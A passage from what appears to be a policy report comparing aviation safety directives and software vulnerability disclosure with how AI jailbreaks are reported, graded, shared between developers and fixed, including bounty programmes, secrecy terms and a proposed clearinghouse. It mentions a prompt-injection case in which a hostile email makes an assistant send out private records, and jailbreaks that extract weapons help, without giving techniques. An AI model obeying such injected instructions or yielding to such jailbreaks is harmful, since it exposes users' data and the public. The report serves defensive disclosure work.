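The paperwork took much longer than the repair. The FAA's order bound US airlines from the day they received it, but the agency didn't publish it until 5 January 2026, 38 days after issuing it, and accepted comments until 19 February. EASA held its own consultation in April. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, clarified which computers had the problem and allowed more kinds of replacement. The regulators first acted on an imperfect description of the problem and corrected it later, which seems right when a repair takes three hours and the danger is the loss of an aircraft.

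### When a bulletin replaced an order: the DC-10

The DC-10 shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the manufacturer's advice to get a dangerous defect fixed. In June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold made part of the cabin floor collapse, which damaged control cables beneath it. Everyone on board survived. The door had come off because it could seem locked to ground staff when its latches hadn't closed properly.

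FAA staff prepared a directive, but the head of the agency accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to deal with the door through service bulletins. One bulletin called for a small window through which staff could check the locking pins, and another for a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle shut on an unlocked door.

On 3 March 1974, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off shortly after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control and all 346 people on board died. The aircraft had the window but not the support plate. It was still at the manufacturer's factory when the bulletin came out, and the factory's records wrongly showed the plate as installed. The FAA made the modifications compulsory after the crash.

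A directive in 1972 might not have saved the aircraft, because Turkish Airlines might have relied on the same false record. But it would have given the airline a legal duty to make sure the work was complete, and its mechanics a reason to look. Without one, the manufacturer supplied the remedy, judged how urgent it was and kept the only record of installing it, so no other organisation had to check any of those steps. An AI developer is in much the same position if it rates a flaw in its own model, announces a fix and gives outsiders no way to test it.

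### When an order told pilots too little: the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Many pilots didn't know the system existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual. The directive warned that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, and it listed possible signs in the cockpit. It told pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motors that move part of the tail. It didn't name MCAS or explain when the system would act. Boeing described MCAS to airlines in a separate message a few days later.

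An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS again responded to false sensor data, and another 157 people died. The pilots had switched off the electric motors, as the directive instructed, but couldn't move the tail surface by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the motors back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The remedy depended on pilots recognising an unfamiliar failure within seconds, so they needed to know what would set the system off and that it would start again if they restored the power too soon. Boeing could argue that the directive contained the steps pilots needed and that a long explanation would only have distracted them. Airlines also had Boeing's separate message for four months before the second crash, so the missing name can't be the whole explanation.

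The other mistake was to let the MAX keep carrying passengers. In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. The agency didn't ground it until after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. Unlike the A320, the MAX had no earlier software to go back to, and US airlines had to wait until November 2020 for permission to fly it again.

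A warning to AI deployers can fail in the same way. "Monitor your system for unusual behaviour" gives the insurer's staff nothing to look for. They need to know that a hostile email can make the assistant send out private records, and that removing its permission to send email will prevent this.

### What AI lacks and what it could build

The A320 case fits the six tasks from the start of this report closely:

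| Task | Who did it for the A320 | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | The FAA, then Airbus and EASA | Reporting duties for airlines and manufacturers |
| Judge the urgency | Airbus proposed, EASA and the FAA decided | A regulator with engineers and legal powers |
| Tell those affected | Airbus and the regulators | Lists of operators and registered owners |
| Supply the fix | Airbus | One company responsible for the design |
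| Apply it | Airlines | Trained mechanics and data loaders |
| Confirm it | Airlines, with inspectors able to check | Signed maintenance records |

AI has no certified types, but a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of a model's weights, could serve part of the same purpose. Unlike any two aircraft, two copies of a model's weights are exactly alike, so a developer can publish the fingerprint and a deployer can use it to check whether its copy is the version in an advisory. This would take little effort, and no regulator would have to approve it. The fingerprint changes when somebody retrains the model, as the bank did, so the bank would also have to record which model it started from.

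Certification would be much harder to build for AI models. Aviation regulators test designs against standards shaped by decades of accidents, but there is no agreed test that can show a model has no serious jailbreaks. Even without certification, a law could make the developer of a named model responsible for advisories and repairs. Everyone would then know who is responsible, which is the most useful part of aviation's type certificate for this purpose.

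Thales, an Airbus supplier, made the A320's computer but told Reuters that it wasn't responsible for the software behind the function in question. Airlines didn't have to settle that question before they could get a repair, because Airbus held the type certificate for the whole aircraft. The bank's assistant differs in that no single company is responsible for all of it.

Parts of a register of deployers already exist in the customer lists of developers and cloud hosts. A regulator wouldn't need to collect the names if it could order each company to forward a warning and confirm it had done so. A complete register isn't realistic for downloaded models, because people can pass on copies, which they can't do with an A320. A narrower register could still be practical for uses where a failure could kill people, such as in hospitals, since there are fewer of those deployers and many already deal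 with a regulator. It should include the model version. Otherwise, it would have the same gap that made airlines lose a day in November 2025.

AI can probably do without licensed maintainers more easily than any other feature of aviation's system. When a developer runs the model itself, its servers can record which version answered each request and whether a filter was on, which is better evidence than a signature. At the bank or the clinic, a named employee could record the old version, the new one, the date and the result of a test. A contract or law could require this without a licensing system, which would take years to set up and have to examine people on methods that change every few months. The DC-10's false record is a good reason to include the test result as well as the signature.

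AI is in some ways easier to fix than an aircraft, because a developer that runs its own model can update it without a cable or data loader. But the A320 had an earlier software version that airlines had already flown safely. With AI, a rollback may not remove the jailbreak, and a new filter may stop only some attempts. A deployer told to switch off its system until a repair is ready might wait a few hours, as most A320 operators did, or many months, as MAX operators did.

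The biggest difference from aviation is that someone may be trying to cause an AI system to fail. Disclosing the A320's vulnerability to solar radiation couldn't make a failure more likely, so Airbus and the regulators could describe the problem publicly. Publishing a jailbreak could teach people to use it before deployers have protected themselves. Sending details only to known deployers, much as the FAA sends an emergency directive, would help only briefly at best, because a message to thousands of organisations is likely to leak. An AI warning therefore has to state what the technique makes possible, which versions it affects and what deployers should change, without explaining how the technique works.

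## How are operators of ordinary software warned?

Software suppliers, like AI companies and unlike aircraft makers, have to assume that attackers will read their warnings. They also have no national register of who runs their products. The usual solution is to keep a flaw secret until a fix exists, then announce both to everyone at once. Most of this is custom, although the European Union and the United States have recently made parts of it law.

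### From a private report to a public warning

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs online shops. By custom, she tells the supplier privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before she publishes anything, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The best-known deadline is 90 days, set by Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. If a fix comes out in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90. In 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, that it has done so.

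The law doesn't require either side to follow this timetable. A supplier keeps to it mainly because Google will publish anyway. Contracts can add duties. For example, a researcher who wants a reward from a company's bounty programme usually has to accept its secrecy rules.

During the embargo, the supplier may also tell a few organisations that need to prepare. Linux, an operating system that runs on many of the world's servers, reaches users through distributors such as Ubuntu and Red Hat, which share a private mailing list for these early warnings. Members must follow the list's rules to stay on it.

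The flaw then gets a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, a number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. An approved numbering authority, often the supplier itself, assigns the number and writes a short record. MITRE, an American non-profit, posts the record on the CVE website, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the US government's civilian networks. The numbering authorities follow rules they accepted when they joined the programme.

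Someone, usually the supplier or a public database, also rates how severe the flaw is. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how hard the attack is, whether it needs an account or a victim's help, and how much damage it can do. Like the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks, the score leaves out how many systems have the flaw. It also leaves out whether anyone is already using the flaw, so a 7 that criminals are using today may be more urgent than a 9 that nobody has exploited.

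The supplier's advisory brings all this together. Good advisories are precise. When CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, warned about a flaw in the web toolkit React, it listed the four vulnerable versions, the three packages that contained the flaw, the other products that might have inherited it and the three versions that fixed it. An operator could compare those version numbers with its own and know what to install.

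Comparing advisories with installed programs by hand is slow for a company with thousands of programs. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard machine-readable format for advisories, so an operator's tools can match a new advisory against a list of installed programs. It also avoids copying errors. *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026), an article from the security company Darktrace, twice gives the React flaw's CVE number with two digits swapped, and an operator who searched for that number wouldn't find the right record.

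Suppliers can use a related but narrower format, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), to state whether a particular product is affected by a flaw, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. The "not affected" status is useful because a product can contain a flawed component without using the dangerous part, and its operators then don't need to spend time on the flaw. Both formats are voluntary for most suppliers.

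Attackers exploit only some of the flaws that receive CVE numbers. Since 2021, CISA has listed exploited flaws in a public catalogue called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, and a clear remedy such as an update. Anyone can use the catalogue to decide what to fix first, but only US federal agencies have a legal duty to act on it.

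The operator has to install the fix. Contracts with customers or insurers may set a deadline, and some industries have their own rules. Many small businesses have neither, and may not have anyone who reads advisories.

### React2Shell: protection before the patch

React is a free toolkit for building websites. In late 2025 a researcher found that an attacker without an account could send a specially made request to some React websites and run programs on their servers. The flaw, later nicknamed React2Shell, received a CVSS score of 10. React (2025) gives most of the dates before disclosure:

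- **29 November:** Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw through the bounty programme of Meta, where React began.
- **30 November:** Meta's security researchers confirmed it and started on a fix with the React team.
- **1 December:** The team had a fix and began working with hosting companies and other open-source projects.
- **2 December:** Cloudflare, a company that many websites' traffic passes through, turned on a filter to block the attack.
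- **3 December:** The React team published the fix and disclosed the flaw.

Cloudflare switched on its filter at 17:00 GMT, the day before most operators could have heard of the flaw. The filter applied to all customers whose React traffic passed through Cloudflare's firewall, including those who paid nothing (Cloudflare, 2025). These operators didn't have to install anything or know about the flaw.

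Attackers were nearly as quick. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted break-ins within hours of disclosure. Paganini (2025), in *AWS*, reports that Amazon's security staff saw China-linked groups doing the same. The React team had held back the technical details until operators could update, but the corrected code was public. Jones writes that within 30 hours of the patch, someone had published an exploit that worked on any vulnerable server. Darktrace later set up a deliberately vulnerable server as a trap, and attackers found it within two minutes.

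An operator that waited for its weekly maintenance to fix the React2Shell flaw could easily have been attacked first. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), an analysis by Japan's national coordinator, JPCERT/CC, describes one victim that several groups attacked within a short time. One of the groups defaced the victim's website.

The filter probably protected many sites in those first hours, although none of these accounts includes a count. It couldn't protect websites whose traffic didn't pass through Cloudflare. Both Cloudflare and the React team told operators to install the update anyway. Cloudflare had to improve its detection a week later, according to its *WAF Release* (2025).

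Responding quickly also caused problems. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Cloudflare's further work against React2Shell caused a widespread outage. Researchers trying to get around the patch found two more flaws, and on 11 December React (2025) told everyone who had updated to update again. The new flaws could stop a website from working or reveal some of its source code, but they couldn't let an attacker take over the server, which the original patch still prevented.

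I would still count the early filter as a success, because a short outage is much better than thousands of hijacked servers.

### A duty on manufacturers: the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the legal duty to report on the manufacturer of a hardware or software product. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act's other requirements, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting rules also cover products already on the market, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

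A manufacturer must report when it learns that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives three deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month.

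Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go through one online platform to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Groups that support open-source software without selling it, which the Act calls stewards, must also report, but only for products they help to develop, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

A manufacturer can't avoid the reporting deadline by not looking for flaws. A customer's complaint or a news story can make it aware of a flaw just as its own engineers can, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The duty to report continues even after support for the product ends. But the manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for flaws, and somebody still has to decide when a vague complaint amounts to awareness.

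Reporting to the authorities doesn't warn operators, so Article 14 of the Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it (Springlex, *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, 2024). Where appropriate, the manufacturer must tell all users, and in a format that software can read. This duty has no deadline in hours, but if the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the national team may do so.

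That last power is useful because a government team with the manufacturer's report has at least some of the facts it needs to warn the public, while a finder who gets only an automated reply from a company usually can't reach its customers. The lack of a fixed deadline for warning users is harder to defend. A manufacturer could send its early warning to the authorities within a day and still be discussing the message to customers with its lawyers a week later. An early message without a remedy may help attackers more than users, which is a reason for flexibility, but users of a product under attack can often protect themselves by disconnecting it.

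The reporting duty also applies only once a flaw is known to be actively exploited. Nobody had reported an attack using React2Shell in the four days between Davidson's report and the public announcement, so the Act would not have required a manufacturer to report the flaw then. The fix was already public when attacks began, so the Act would have done little to speed it up, though it could have helped operators who hadn't heard about the fix.

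### A duty on operators: Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal civilian agencies, as software operators, to fix flaws in their systems by set deadlines. It replaced CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalogue of exploited flaws. National security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt.

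The deadline depends on four questions. Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can strangers reach the system over a public network such as the internet? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would it give the attacker total control or only partial control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations, which fit into a small table:

| Attack | In the catalogue, system exposed | In the catalogue, system not exposed | Not in the catalogue, system exposed | Not in the catalogue, system not exposed |
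|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

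The deadline runs in calendar days from when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue or when the agency finds the flaw on a system and records it, whichever comes first, according to the text in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency gets more time if it takes a server off the internet, and usually gets less if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue.

In the three-day cases, an agency may need to check for intruders as well as install an update, because a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside the system. CISA's guidance, summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, recommends that the agency decide within two hours of a catalogue entry whether it has to make this check. It should then save evidence that would be lost if the computer were turned off, install critical patches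 within 24 hours, and report what it found within 72 hours.

CISA also checks whether agencies have made the fixes, a task that CERT/CC's general table of duties assigns to no one. Agencies must report their progress, automatically if possible, and let CISA scan their public systems from outside. The scans could reveal that a website an agency reported as patched is still vulnerable.

Agencies must start meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026. Contractors aren't bound unless their contracts say so, but agencies must review those contracts. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, will require cloud companies to follow matching rules from the same date and will withdraw certification from those that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). Its rules require a cloud company to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has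 evidence that they can't, which is sensible because AI keeps making automation easier.

The deadlines still leave three gaps. An agency can't install a patch that doesn't exist, attackers may exploit a flaw before CISA lists it, and they may strike before the deadline passes. For React2Shell, the directive would give an agency with an exposed React server three days, and the first attacks came within hours. CISA describes its deadlines as the latest acceptable date, but an operator that aims for the deadline could still be attacked before it patches.

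The Act and the directive cover different parts of the problem. Even after a European manufacturer has reported a flaw and told its users, it can't make them install the fix. CISA can order an agency to install a fix, but this directive doesn't let it require a supplier to write one.

### Is the old timetable failing?

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, thinks AI has made the 90-day wait obsolete. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises the three cases behind his argument, and they aren't equally strong.

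In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online store without paying. The store told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Others may have found the flaw and kept quiet, and if so, secrecy protected the store much less than it hoped. But this is a single anecdote about an unnamed company, and it doesn't establish how many of the eleven used AI. The store had also left the flaw open for six weeks after the first report, so the repeated reports may be due as much to its delay as to the speed of the researchers.

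Anand's second case concerns a set of React security fixes from 2026. He compared the old code with the new and, with a language model's help, had a working exploit in 30 minutes. He says this used to take experienced people days. This is again a single anecdote, from a skilled person who didn't time himself without the model, and his exploit could make a server stop responding but couldn't take it over. Even so, half an hour is far less time than most operators need to test and install an update. Hosts couldn't necessarily block attacks in the meantime. When Cloudflare published *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026), it was still investigating whether it could safely filter attacks on three serious flaws in that set.

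The third case is much better documented. Hyunwoo Kim found two flaws in Linux, together called Dirty Frag, that let an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it. He reported them privately on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to a mailing list for Linux developers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. On 7 May he gave the details to the Linux distributors' private list, with an embargo until 12 May. Also on 7 May, somebody else published an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then released everything, with the distributors' agreement.

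At that moment there was "no patch or CVE", he said in a message quoted in The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. Greg KH (2026), a Linux maintainer, announced a CVE number for the first flaw the next morning. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

SiCk (2026), who also published an exploit on 7 May, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that his did not come from a leak. He says he had no contact with the private list, didn't know about the embargo, and worked backwards from the repair after seeing it in the public Linux code and recognising the flaw it fixed. If he is right, an embargo on the explanation couldn't have kept the flaw secret, because anyone could already read the repair. He doesn't mention using AI, so Dirty Frag is better evidence that embargoes are fragile for open-source software than that AI has made them ineffective.

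React2Shell is stronger evidence than Anand's first two cases because several organisations saw the attacks independently. But it was an unusually easy and valuable target, and most flaws don't attract as much attention. Operators also seem to be getting slower at fixing flaws. *CISA BOD 26-04 FAQ vulnerability remediation impact*, published by Tenable, cites a Verizon report that only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Tenable sells tools for this work, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the figure comes from Verizon.

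CISA's directive is a better general rule than Anand's advice to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and fix it at once. The directive requires agencies to fix the worst flaws within three days and lets them leave some others until the next upgrade. Anand's advice is right for a flaw like React2Shell, but it doesn't allow enough for the harm that hurried fixes can do, as the Cloudflare outage shows. Staff who treat every flaw as an emergency will also soon have no time for real emergencies.

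Operators clearly can't count on the weeks that the old timetable assumed between a public fix and the first attack. There is less evidence on whether suppliers should still get up to 90 days to release a fix. That depends on how often attackers find the same flaw independently, which can't be determined from one story about an online store.

### Why jailbreaks don't fit the system

The usual process for handling software flaws works well for ordinary bugs in AI products. If a chatbot has a login fault, its supplier can correct the code, assign a CVE number and publish an advisory. A jailbreak is harder to handle at nearly every step.

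Operators who read the React advisory could replace version 19.2.0 with 19.2.1. An AI model may have no safe version to switch to. The DeepSeek jailbreak, for example, worked on both the old version and the new one. A developer that runs its own model may also change a safety classifier without changing the model's name, so customers can't tell from the name whether they have the protection. An advisory would need to identify the safeguards as well as the model, perhaps with a version number for each.

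A developer's fix for an AI system may work only in part. A new classifier might stop most attempts at a jailbreak but miss the same request in different words. React's patch, by contrast, stopped attackers from taking over servers through the original flaw, and it still did so after researchers found other problems nearby. None of the four VEX answers describes a partial fix. "Fixed" would give a deployer false confidence, while "affected" would hide the improvement. It would be more useful to publish how many attempts succeeded before and after the change, and to name the test.

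Directive 26-04 has a similar problem because it defines remediation as eliminating the flaw. Perhaps only switching off the model would be certain to eliminate a jailbreak. FedRAMP's approach is more promising. Once a cloud company has reduced the danger so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet, FedRAMP doesn't always require a full repair. An AI deployer could similarly reduce the danger by removing a model's access to customer records, even if the jailbreak still produced forbidden text.

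A fix for a jailbreak can interrupt legitimate work. Most React users lost nothing when they installed the patch, since no honest customer needed to run programs on their servers. But a filter that blocks help with dangerous viruses may also block requests from a hospital laboratory, and one that blocks help with cyberattacks may stop a security company from testing its own network. These customers have a reason to delay the fix or look for a model without it. The developer can't avoid this entirely, because the same answer may be safe for one person and dangerous for another. It can still test the filter on ordinary requests and state in the advisory what work the filter is likely to interrupt, so that the hospital can arrange an exception or another tool before the filter takes effect.

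## How does a reported jailbreak reach every affected developer?

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to fix its own, because none of them can change a rival's. React2Shell was simpler to fix, since one patch from the React team worked for everyone who used React. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon out of five companies' models and reports it to one of them. That company blocks it within a week. Anyone who wants that help can still get it from the other four, so the public is hardly safer. Those four companies need to hear about the jailbreak from the researcher, the first company or an intermediary.

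The researcher may not know that the other four models have the same weakness. To find out, she would have to try the jailbreak on them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. A developer can make the comparison more easily. After the report that led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and wrote that these models could find the same software vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found, though they may have done so without any jailbreak. Anthropic had a good reason to run these tests, because the result made its own model seem less dangerous. A developer that has quietly fixed a jailbreak has much less reason to help its rivals fix it too.

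### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages mostly support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the companies' reporting routes, but also complicate it. The main routes are Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a newer Anthropic programme for cyber jailbreaks, the email address in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, and the biological bounty that OpenAI (2026) made ongoing in July.

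| Route | What the company accepts | Secrecy agreement | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats, from accepted applicants | Yes | $35,000 |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, from anyone | No | None |
| Anthropic's email address | Any jailbreak | None mentioned | None mentioned |
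| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test, from accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000 |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' pages mention only biology. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, like the one Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI, therefore seems to fall outside both bounties.

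The essay is too harsh on Anthropic when it claims that a finder outside the bounty has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. Anyone can email one to the company, though doing so may not be safe. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days and not to sue people who follow its rules, but that policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that either promise applies. It is also somewhat unclear where to write, because Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 gave a different address. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often use two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

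The cyber programme, which Anthropic launched when it brought Fable 5 back after the shutdown, is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. They suspect that Anthropic opened this programme because of government pressure, since it keeps the biological one closed even though the danger there is at least as serious.

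Google considers jailbreaks a long-term problem, leaves them out of its disclosure programme and prefers users to report bad answers inside the product. The survey by Longpre and colleagues confirms part of this. It found that Google recognised four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme, and sent content violations elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting tools inside the product. A thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" gave no receipt, and a form for reporting illegal content carried a notice that submitting it did not guarantee action. Neither had a place to explain a technique rather than complain about one answer.

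Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some newer defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples, so a company using such a defence needs those examples. Google is probably right that no single repair will end jailbreaks, but that isn't a reason to refuse a detailed report of one.

Their essay is the only evidence here that Meta excludes jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI, which may have fixed it without telling him, so he had no way of knowing whether the danger had passed.

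### What the secrecy agreements prevent

Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has a confidentiality agreement that covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". If our researcher joins one of these programmes and later learns that her jailbreak works on a rival's model, she may need permission to warn the rival. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous, and they object that the agreements can also keep findings from governments.

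Anthropic's other policies make its position less clear. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them separately, and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. It made the same promise in its bug bounty policy. But both documents exclude jailbreaks, so a participant in the biological bounty can't rely on them. Anthropic could settle this by adding a sentence to the bounty's terms.

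The restriction applies only to the finder. Under the same terms, Anthropic may store, share or publish whatever participants submit, for safety research and related purposes. It could therefore warn the other four developers itself, but the terms do not require it to.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a fix may stop only some attempts, so even a "resolved" jailbreak can be worth hiding. But this justifies hiding the technique more than hiding the jailbreak's existence. Secrecy also fits poorly with how Anthropic treats flaws that it finds in other people's software. It aims to share details of those publicly after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once there is a patch.

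Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also add exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. This is a good compromise because it keeps secret the details that attackers need. Without it, some finders will keep avoiding the agreements by posting jailbreaks on X, where every developer and attacker can see them.

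Secrecy also hides how companies grade the reports. Anthropic sets bounties using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion", so outsiders can't check whether it underrated a finding. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release. Even so, in Gleave's experience, developers listen to its findings but dispute the severity, choose their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act. He and Barton-Cooper want a published rubric and, ideally, an appeal to an independent expert. If a developer's managers overrule the expert, the published statistics should include the decision.

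### What the Forum's members tell one another

In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025), the Frontier Model Forum announced the only arrangement built for passing jailbreaks directly between competitors. Members then began sharing information in a pilot that included Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped alert researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

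The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in leading models, including jailbreaks;
- threats, such as a group trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

A Frontier Model Forum member that receives a jailbreak may use it only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including training a model to resist the technique, improving a filter, testing for the same weakness and preparing for an incident. For example, if OpenAI told Google about a jailbreak, Google could use it to train a classifier, but not in an advertisement about OpenAI's weak safeguards. Sharing is voluntary, and no member has promised to pass on every jailbreak it learns of.

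It is hard to tell how well this works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged whole "jailbreak repositories" and used shared information to improve their safeguards. It gave no figures for how many jailbreaks members shared, how soon they shared them or how many the recipients then blocked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for data on how much members use the channel, which the Forum could publish without revealing any technique.

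Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Forum, since outsiders would see little evidence of confidential sharing. Still, a finder who reports a jailbreak to one member can't count on the others hearing about it.

The Forum's membership is a clearer limit. Of the eight companies whose services CERT/CC listed for one of its 2025 jailbreaks, five took part in the Forum's pilot, but DeepSeek, Mistral and X didn't. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. That would be the most useful extension, because attackers have good reason to choose the models whose developers hear of jailbreaks last.

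### CERT/CC as a go-between

CERT/CC can contact a company whether or not it belongs to any group. Two people each reported one of the 2025 jailbreaks, and CERT/CC notified seven companies, including the three outside the Forum's pilot. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, a finder can also report to CERT/CC anonymously, while only three of the twelve systems they examined allow anonymous reports.

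The notice shows how badly the categories used for ordinary software fit jailbreaks. CERT/CC's text lists DeepSeek among the services on which both jailbreaks worked, but the company-by-company record gives DeepSeek's status for one of them as "Not Affected". DeepSeek had disputed what to call that jailbreak, but a reader could easily conclude that it didn't work on DeepSeek.

Most of the companies sent no statement for the record. But Cullen, who wrote the 2025 notice, also wrote one about a jailbreak reported by one of the same finders, and that notice includes a reply thanking him and promising further work on the model's safeguards. CERT/CC can ask for such replies but can't demand them. Its main leverage is that it will eventually publish, but publishing a jailbreak also helps attackers. The 2025 notice outlined both techniques while most companies' records still contained no confirmation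 of a fix.

### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to remove the repeated work of reporting. Longpre and colleagues built it after comparing twelve existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts came from AI developers, universities, coordinators, bounty platforms and other groups. Some security researchers also used early versions to report real flaws they had already found.

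The twelve systems differ widely. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form from MITRE's project on attacks against AI has 53. Eight of the systems involve some coordination with other organisations, and nine allow public disclosure. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five models may therefore have to fill in five different forms and follow five sets of rules.

With FLARE-AI, our researcher would fill in one form. She would first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. (The system directs people with such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing it can be a crime.) Her answers determine the later questions, only a few of which are compulsory. She names the affected models, and FLARE-AI suggests which developers, security agencies, coordinators and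 public databases to notify. She chooses the recipients, and the system sends each one the same report in a format that software can read. If she prefers, she can download the report and send it herself.

This would save her time, but she would still have to find out which models the jailbreak works on. FLARE-AI can't release her from a secrecy agreement or make anyone open the report. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes to future research. They acknowledge that most of the organisations they consulted are North American or European, and their list of developers doesn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral. The system can only help with those developers' models if the companies accept its reports.

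### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do more of the work. Their clearinghouse would have four functions:

1. **Take in reports.** It would accept them all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
2. **Grade them.** It would apply one severity rubric to every developer's models, with outside specialists to check whether the dangerous answers are real.
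3. **Coordinate the fix and the disclosure.** It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share fixes, for example by hosting examples for training classifiers.
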